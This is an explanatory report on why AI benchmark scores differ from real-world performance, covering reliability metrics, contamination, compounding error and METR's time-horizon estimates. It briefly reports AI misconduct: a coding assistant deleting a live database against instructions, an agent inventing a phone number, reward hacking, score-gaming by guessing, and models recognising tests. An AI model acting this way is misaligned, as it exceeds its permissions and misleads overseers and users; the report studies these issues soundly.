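# The gap between laboratory AI capability results and performance in real-world deployment

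## What the gap is and how it is measured

The transfer gap in AI is the difference between what a test result suggests a system will do in deployment and what it does there. Deployment means use for the system's real purpose, by real users, with real consequences. Results can vary greatly even between tests. In Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the best robot-control method averages 89.4% success on short manipulation tasks in one simulator, while the best team completes 12.4% of full-length household chores in another. Because both figures come from simulators, neither measures how robots perform in real homes.

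Most of the tests at issue are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that let people compare AI systems. Developers announce new models with benchmark scores, and companies use those scores to choose models. *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), a Microsoft article by one of the company's developer advocates, describes managers who pick the top model on a leaderboard and order a whole team to switch to it. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such benchmarks a common tool that is useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but adds that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

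### The four parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of tasks, an environment in which the system works on them, a grader that judges each result, and a score that summarizes the judgements. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, are 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. The environment is a copy of the project's code from the time of the issue, together with a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. A model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal is called an agent. Grading is automated. A program runs the project's software tests, and a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. The score is the percentage of issues with a passing solution.

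All four parts change in deployment. The tasks differ because a company's programmers mostly work on private code that the model has never seen, under in-house conventions that no public project shares. Their requests are also less self-contained. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a review of faults in coding benchmarks, points out that people wrote open-source issues for other people, often as part of a long exchange between contributors and maintainers. Without the rest of that exchange, the text of an issue does not always specify the job.

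The environment differs because benchmark harnesses tend to be minimal. According to Microsoft, a working programmer's setup adds documentation servers, files of standing instructions, dozens of other open files, and extensions competing for the model's attention. Some of these additions help a model and others hinder it, and the balance varies by model. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. A score from one harness therefore describes a combination of harness and model that a customer may never run.

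The grader changes most between the laboratory and deployment. A client, doctor or project maintainer replaces the grading program and applies standards that nobody has fully written down. Often there is no grader at all. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript, the record of everything it did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A benchmark can check this automatically, while a customer may not discover that the reservation is missing until they reach the airport.

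A benchmark score can represent either accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 separates the two. The wider figure is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. In deployment, a company's workload may not resemble that population at all. Benchmark scores also usually weight every task equally, whereas in a business one failure in a hundred tasks may cost more than the other ninety-nine earn.

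### Capability, reliability and usefulness

Asking whether an AI system "can do" a job may mean asking whether it can do the job at all (capability), whether it does so dependably (reliability), or whether it leaves anyone better off (usefulness). These need separate measurements, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Capability is the best performance a system can achieve. It depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out that performance, and it allows for several tries. The usual statistic is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds over repeated attempts and changed conditions. One statistic for it is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are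 independent, the chance that three in a row succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Over ten attempts, a user who needs all ten to succeed has about a 6% chance of getting that, while a user who needs only one success has a chance of more than 99.99%.

Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how consistently they perform each task. For example, two agents might both average 75% on a set of 100 tasks, but one solves the same 75 tasks every time, while the other has a 75% chance of solving each task. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but not the second, because it is equally likely to fail at any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference as outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all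 tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. The first agent scores 1, the maximum, and the second scores 0.25.

The same researchers, at Princeton University, treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure kills people. Robustness is how well performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases a request. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how rarely an agent breaks its operating rules and how little harm follows when it does. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters.

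The researchers then tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two benchmarks: 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the assistant tasks. Most models coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but many had trouble when the same instruction was paraphrased. Recent models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they were not much more consistent from run to run, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The study shows that accuracy can rise without an equal rise in reliability, though with two benchmarks and one harness for each, it cannot establish that reliability lags everywhere.

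How much reliability a job requires depends on whether someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable working alone.

Usefulness is harder to measure because it depends on the recipient as well as the system. A flawed output can still be a useful first draft, and correct work can be useless if it arrives late, if nobody needed it, or if checking it takes longer than doing the job by hand. A formula like pass@k can't measure usefulness, because someone has to review the output and decide whether to accept it, and then someone has to use it.

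### Three forms of gap, in either direction

A gap in level is the difference, at one moment, between a test score and the success rate by a standard closer to real use. A gap in rate is a difference in how fast the two improve. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for both in coding. For its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated grader. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points below the test score, after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Their acceptance rate was also rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, though METR regards this result as weak evidence.

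A gap in rate, where test scores rise faster than real-world performance, does not by itself show that the relation between the two has changed. Suppose clients always accept half of the work that passes a test. If the test score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, acceptance rises from 30% to 40%. The gap widens from 30 points to 40, and acceptance gains only half as many points as the test score, but anyone who knew the ratio could have predicted this. A falling ratio is more worrying for forecasters, because each new point on the test then adds less in use than the one before.

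Neither scale can measure a gap in kind, which consists of failures that the test could not detect. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A benchmark that checks only whether code passes its tests would not record such a failure, so we cannot infer from a model's improvement from 80% to 90% on that benchmark how likely it is to delete a database.

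Gaps in level and rate can be negative, meaning that the system does better in use than its test results suggested. Faulty grading is one cause. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks could not be reproduced exactly because they involved randomness. Fixing the bugs and using a less restrictive harness raised the score to 95%. In a flight-booking test, the same model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better result than the official answer, but the grader recorded a failure. Neither case measured performance in deployment, but a buyer who relied on the 42% score would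 have greatly underestimated the model.

AI systems may also get help in deployment that they don't get in a test. The agents in METR's study had a single attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR also thinks that better prompting and elicitation could remove many of the faults the maintainers found. Microsoft, an experienced practitioner, argues that a model with a lower benchmark score may outperform a higher-scoring one in a setting with many tools and long instructions, but it gives no measurements to support this.

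In a NIST (2025) pilot study, one chatbot scored worse in scripted tests than in realistic use, while another scored better. The study used model testing, where the prompts follow a script; red teaming, where people try to make the system break its rules; and field testing, where people use it for ordinary purposes in realistic settings. It published example risk scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores being worse. A meal-planning chatbot scored 6.30 in the scripted test and 2.80 in the field. A chatbot for television fans, which had to avoid spoilers, scored 2.29 in the scripted test and 4.29 in the field. Some of the difference arises because the field scores include users' own opinions and the scripted scores do not. Using only the expert annotators' ratings, the field scores are 3.56 for meals and 3.58 for television, which narrows both gaps but does not reverse them. The scripts were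 also short, with eight prompts for meals and three for television, and one meal prompt asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which most field testers probably did not want. Since each example covers only one application, the scores are only illustrative.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm gives an agent 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. The automated grader passes 80 of the results. The client would accept 45, all of them among the 80, and ends up using 30.

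| Ratio | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80% | How often does the agent satisfy the automated grader? (the benchmark score) |
| 45 of 80 | 56% | How often does a pass from the grader mean that the client would accept the work? |
| 45 of 100 | 45% | How often does the agent produce acceptable work? |
| 30 of 45 | 67% | How much of the acceptable work does the client have a use for? |
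| 30 of 100 | 30% | How much of what the agent attempts ends up in use? |

The gap in level is 35 points if the buyer cares about acceptance and 50 if the buyer cares about use. A better agent could raise the number of accepted tasks above 45. It might do little to raise the share of accepted work that gets used above 67%, because the client may have shelved a project or run out of time to read the work. None of the ratios measures reliability, since each task had one attempt. To measure reliability, the firm would have to run the whole set several more times and see whether the same 80 tasks passed.

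The example also assumes that the client would reject everything the grader failed, but some of those 20 results might be good. The sign of the gap depends on which kind of grading error is more common. If the grader had passed only 40 results, and the client would have accepted 30 of those plus 25 of the 60 failures, the acceptance rate would be 55% and the gap would be -15 points.

### Kinds of evidence

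Studies of the gap differ in how many of the benchmark's four parts they change. Regrading keeps the tasks and the environment and replaces only the grader, so any difference it finds must come from the grading. Records of systems at work differ from the benchmark in all four parts at once. They are closest to what a buyer wants to know, but they do little to explain why a result differs from the test. They are also open to selection effects, distortions that arise when the people or tasks studied differ systematically from those left out. Users hand an agent the jobs they expect it to do well, so a high success rate in a company's logs may not extend to the jobs users kept for themselves.

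| Kind of evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Anyone can rerun it on thousands of tasks without putting users at risk | It creates false confidence if its tasks or grader differ from real use |
| Trend across successive models | It gives a rate of improvement, which a single score cannot | It inherits every fault of the underlying test |
| Expert regrading of test output | It isolates the effect of the grader | Experts are expensive and disagree with one another |
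| Test built from paid jobs | Someone valued the tasks enough to pay for them | The job loses its client, its history and the chance to ask questions |
| Field test with recruited users | People bring their own goals and wording | Little depends on the result for them |
| Randomised experiment | A comparison group shows what the AI changed | It is slow, and newer models may appear before the results do |
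| Records of deployed systems | They cover real work at full scale | There is often no agreed right answer to check against, and users choose the tasks |
| Incident reports | They reveal failures that nobody thought to test for | They leave out the successes, so they give no failure rate |

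## Why a test score may not carry over to use

Several factors can make a test score overstate or understate how well a model performs in deployment. How the gap should change as models improve depends on its causes, so anyone extrapolating from a score needs some idea of which ones apply.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A benchmark for "reasoning" has low construct validity if a model can score well on it without reasoning well.

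Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no fixed dataset can be a valid measure of general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street storybook about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but has an arbitrary set of rooms. Their main cases were ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language exercises. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards general visual or linguistic understanding. According to Raji and colleagues, the makers of such benchmarks mostly choose tasks that are easy to obtain, without a theory of the ability they want to measure. They don't object to narrower benchmarks. Shared tests developed around practical jobs such as speech recognition, where people can check whether the test resembles the job.

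In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers consider GSM8K, a set of word problems, a generally valid test of grade-school maths. But solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a higher score need not mean better logical reasoning. The review identifies weaknesses in benchmark design but does not measure how far any particular score misleads.

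Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. In a subset of the benchmarks, the scoring format predicted how similar two rankings would be better than the concept being tested did. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one of its questions, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

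Some of this overlap may come from a general ability that raises every score, which Desai and colleagues did not separate out. In that case the scores are still informative about the models, but a benchmark's label adds little. A buyer who needs strong reasoning gains less than they might expect from choosing the top model on a "reasoning" test.

### Distribution shift and underspecification

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train and test a system and the cases it meets in deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink helped predict the diagnosis in the data. In deployment, the classifier would help make that judgement before a doctor had marked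 the lesion.

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Developers can't tell these models apart by their test scores, so which one they get is a matter of chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Distribution shift lowered the average, and underspecification widened the spread. A copy's score on the ordinary test gave little indication of how it would do on the pixelated images.

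They found the same pattern in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Such systems are meant partly to help clinics that are short of doctors, and those clinics use many kinds of camera. Ten versions of the model, again differing only by chance, performed less consistently on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but not for the fifth.

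These models are small and old by current standards. Repeating the experiment on today's largest models would mean paying to train each one many times, so the size of the effect in them is uncertain. If it is large, two models with equal scores can have quite different transfer gaps, and a correction worked out for one model may not suit its successor.

The test situation can itself be a kind of distribution shift. During a test, some models produce text that identifies the situation as a possible test, which makes their behaviour there weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

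### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their answers, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train on text from the web, where people publish and discuss benchmarks. A contaminated score partly reflects memory of the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from three companies could reproduce details of some of the benchmark's problems or solutions.

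Developers usually defend against this by searching for overlapping text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a scan of all the training data for sequences of eight words or word fragments that also appear in any of 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026% of documents in any type of data contained a match, and the developers removed those that matched the 18 benchmarks for which they report results.

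A search for matching text misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of one model, Olmo 3, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

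Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark and then tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both. When they mixed in duplicates at only 4 per 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy still rose by 10 to 11 points on the half whose duplicates the models had not seen. They call this shallow generalisation, because scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve.

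The effect varied between benchmarks, and paraphrased duplicates added only 7 points on the unseen half of MBPP. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows what such exposure would do but doesn't show that published MuSR scores are inflated. Olmo 3 also scored near chance on the related benchmark they compared with MuSR, which makes a small improvement there hard to detect.

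### Training on whatever can be graded

Test scores can overstate a model's usefulness even if no test items leak into the training data. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good grade. Any task with an automated grader can therefore become training material. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a platform for this kind of training. A test designer who wanted a gradable task that did not overstate the models' usefulness at all would have to make it more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

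It is much harder to train models in this way on messy tasks, which have unclear goals, missing context, changing conditions or no quick check of success. Such tasks make up a large part of most jobs. If training concentrates on tidy tasks, scores on those tasks should rise faster than performance on messy ones. A model can even become less useful as its score rises. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice medical questions, where a model raises its score by always guessing, although a doctor using it would be better served by the answer "I don't know" when the model is unsure.

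However, skills learned on gradable tasks may carry over to messy ones. A model that has learned to trace a bug from a failing test has probably learned something about tracing bugs in general. The gap grows only if this carry-over is incomplete, and Kapoor and colleagues do not measure how complete it is. Microsoft also argues that optimisation makes benchmark scores improve faster than real-world outcomes, but it gives no data either. The argument is plausible, and testing it requires measuring performance on both kinds of task over time.

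### Compounding error

A long job can fail even if every step is easy. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
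| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who judges an agent by short tests will therefore expect too much of it on long jobs. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that small gains on short tests can also hide large gains on long jobs. Under the same assumptions, an agent with per-step accuracy p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a success rate of 50%, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps about tenfold, from 69 to 693.

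Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's data on software and research tasks to suggest that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. If so, doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a human about 52 seconds or less.

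In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant rate predicts. Two curves that fit the data about equally well also gave very different estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, with one estimate a twentieth of the other.

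Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half a 10% risk. Average success over 10 steps is 63%. A constant rate would imply 39% over 20 steps (0.63 squared, before rounding), but the true figure is 47%. The risk seems to fall only because most of the high-risk tasks have already failed. In four experiments on an artificial task, Zhao also found that models made more mistakes on the same opening steps when those steps belonged to a task twice as long, so accuracy per step was not the fixed property of the model that the constant-rate formula assumes.

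The formula also misleads because agents can notice and repair their mistakes. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They did worse when a problem produced no error signal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the original mistake came a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover. An AI model annotated the runs, although the researchers compared some of its judgements with human labels.

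When agents persist in a mistake, results can be worse than pⁿ, the success rate expected if each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), this formula predicted that Qwen3 30B would complete 33.0% of long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. Yet average success across the ten models tested was about the same on very long tasks (52.1%) as on long ones (50.5%), although compounding alone would have lowered it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It reports that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict.

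The amount of feedback an agent gets during a job is likely to affect its success as much as the job's length does. Faulty code often produces an error message, which gives the agent a chance to recover. A wrong assumption in a market report usually goes unnoticed until a reader objects, so a coding score may be a poor guide to success on reports that take a similar amount of time.

### Why tests can understate ability

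Benchmarks contain hundreds of tasks, which limits the money and time available for each. Kapoor and colleagues note that Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. That would be too expensive to repeat for every task in a benchmark. In their own experiment, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost the location of some login credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A benchmark with a $100 limit could easily have recorded the run as a failure.

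Agents in tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured, such as a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often they may use a website. In deployment, a person can often remove such an obstacle in seconds. But a single success with human help shows that an agent can do the task, and is little evidence that it can do so reliably. The app-building agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review process, which a pass-or-fail score would not have recorded.

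Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can be difficult in itself. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from an older project called HELM, the two agreed well on ten shared benchmarks (average correlation 0.74). On four others, where a free-text answer had to match a label exactly, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and those of Desai and colleagues did not. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that changing the prompt can change how models rank.

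Graders that reject correct answers also lower scores, as in the CORE-Bench case. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed. Faulty grading does not simply cancel out contamination, because it can favor models that have seen the answers. If a grader requires a function name that the instructions never mention, a model that remembers the published solution can pass while a more capable model that has never seen it fails.

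Finally, a score measures a model's performance only at the time of the test. If users later give the same model better tools, such as access to a company's documents, its performance can improve while the published score stays the same.

### Fixed, shrinking and growing gaps

These causes lead to different expectations about future models. In the table below, a fixed gap means that success in deployment stays at about the same fraction of the test score.

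| Cause | Usual error in the score | Expected gap as models improve | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low construct validity | Too high | Fixed | The test keeps measuring the same mixture of abilities |
| Distribution shift | Too high | Shrinking | Broader training covers more of the cases met in use |
| Underspecification | Either | No trend | Chance differences between models |
| Contamination | Too high | Growing until testers replace the test | More copies and paraphrases reach the training data |
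| Training on gradable tasks | Too high | Growing if carry-over is incomplete | Messy tasks receive less of the training |
| Compounding error | Too high for long jobs | Shrinking for jobs of a given length | Small gains per step add up |
| Test recognition | Uncertain | Growing if more models recognise tests | Behaviour in tests becomes less typical |
| Weak elicitation and small budgets | Too low | Growing if test methods stay the same | Better agents can make use of more time and money |
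| Faulty graders | Too low | Fixed | The same share of correct answers fails |
| Tools added after release | Too low | Growing until someone repeats the test | The published score stays the same |

The evidence behind these expectations is uneven. For distribution shift, D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier trained on far more images. Heavy pixelation lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points, compared with 56 for the smaller one. For compounding error, the formula implies that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises success on a 100-step job from 37% to 90%. But the gap can widen again if users respond by assigning longer jobs. For contamination, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that apparent progress on a test diverges from progress in the underlying skill, and that easy items are the most likely to leak. If so, the hard items on an old benchmark may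 remain informative after the overall score no longer is.

Several causes usually operate at once, and those that raise scores can hide those that lower them, so a small gap is weak evidence that a test is sound. New questions can help separate the causes. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on fresh questions similar to those in GSM8K, which points to contamination. But if training has taught a model the style of a benchmark, as in the MuSR experiment, its scores on new questions in the same style will be inflated too, and only a different kind of task will reveal the problem.

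## How fast capabilities are improving

How the transfer gap changes over time depends partly on how fast test performance is rising. An ordinary benchmark measures this poorly because its scale stops at 100%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it with tools. The next model can gain at most 25.8 points, however much better it is. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them.

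*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The measure has no built-in maximum. In a summary of the paper, METR explained that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but had trouble stringing many steps together, so task length was a natural measure of difficulty.

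### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins by timing skilled people on the tasks it gives AI agents. Its suite for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for each.

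METR runs each model on each task, usually six to eight times, and an automated grader marks each run as a pass or fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing grade without completing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that the probability p of completing a task depends on the task's length t in this way:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

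This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's passes and failures, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is easiest to find from the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which equal (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the 80% horizon shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These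 imply a β of about 0.81, which can be used in the odds formula to calculate the horizon at any other success rate.

| Required success rate | Odds of success | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 9 minutes (from the formula) |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 29 seconds (from the formula) |

METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The last row is therefore not a reliable estimate of what GPT-5 could do, though it does show how quickly the curve falls.

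A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, although people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency across many models. If repeated runs were independent, METR's curves would predict identical results on every run in about 60% of cases, but the actual share was 83%. The horizon does not show which tasks an agent always fails.

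### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones, but their performance on both was improving at a similar pace. That similarity may not extend beyond the study's task suite, where even the messiest tasks came with clear instructions and an automated grader.

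In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 others, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Recent progress appeared faster on the revised suite than on the old one.

| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
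| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update, November 2026 | Recent frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The choice of tasks affects these rates. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one, and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old suite and 89 with the new one. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty and considers the new suite better overall. But the two suites share 155 tasks, as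 Zhao points out, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### Running out of long tasks

Within weeks of the revision, the leading models were becoming too capable for the suite to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

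The interval is wide because so few tasks are long enough to test such a model. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and its location depends largely on assumptions about the curve. In a research note from spring 2026, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

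Other reasonable choices also moved the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Most of Opus 4.6's drop came from five machine-learning research tasks on which it did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

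On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

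That is slower than the 89 days in version 1.1, but the difference does not show that progress has slowed. The January revision alone changed the estimate for the period since 2024 by 20 days, and the November update changed the tasks again.

### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included tasks for which success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs, and its employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

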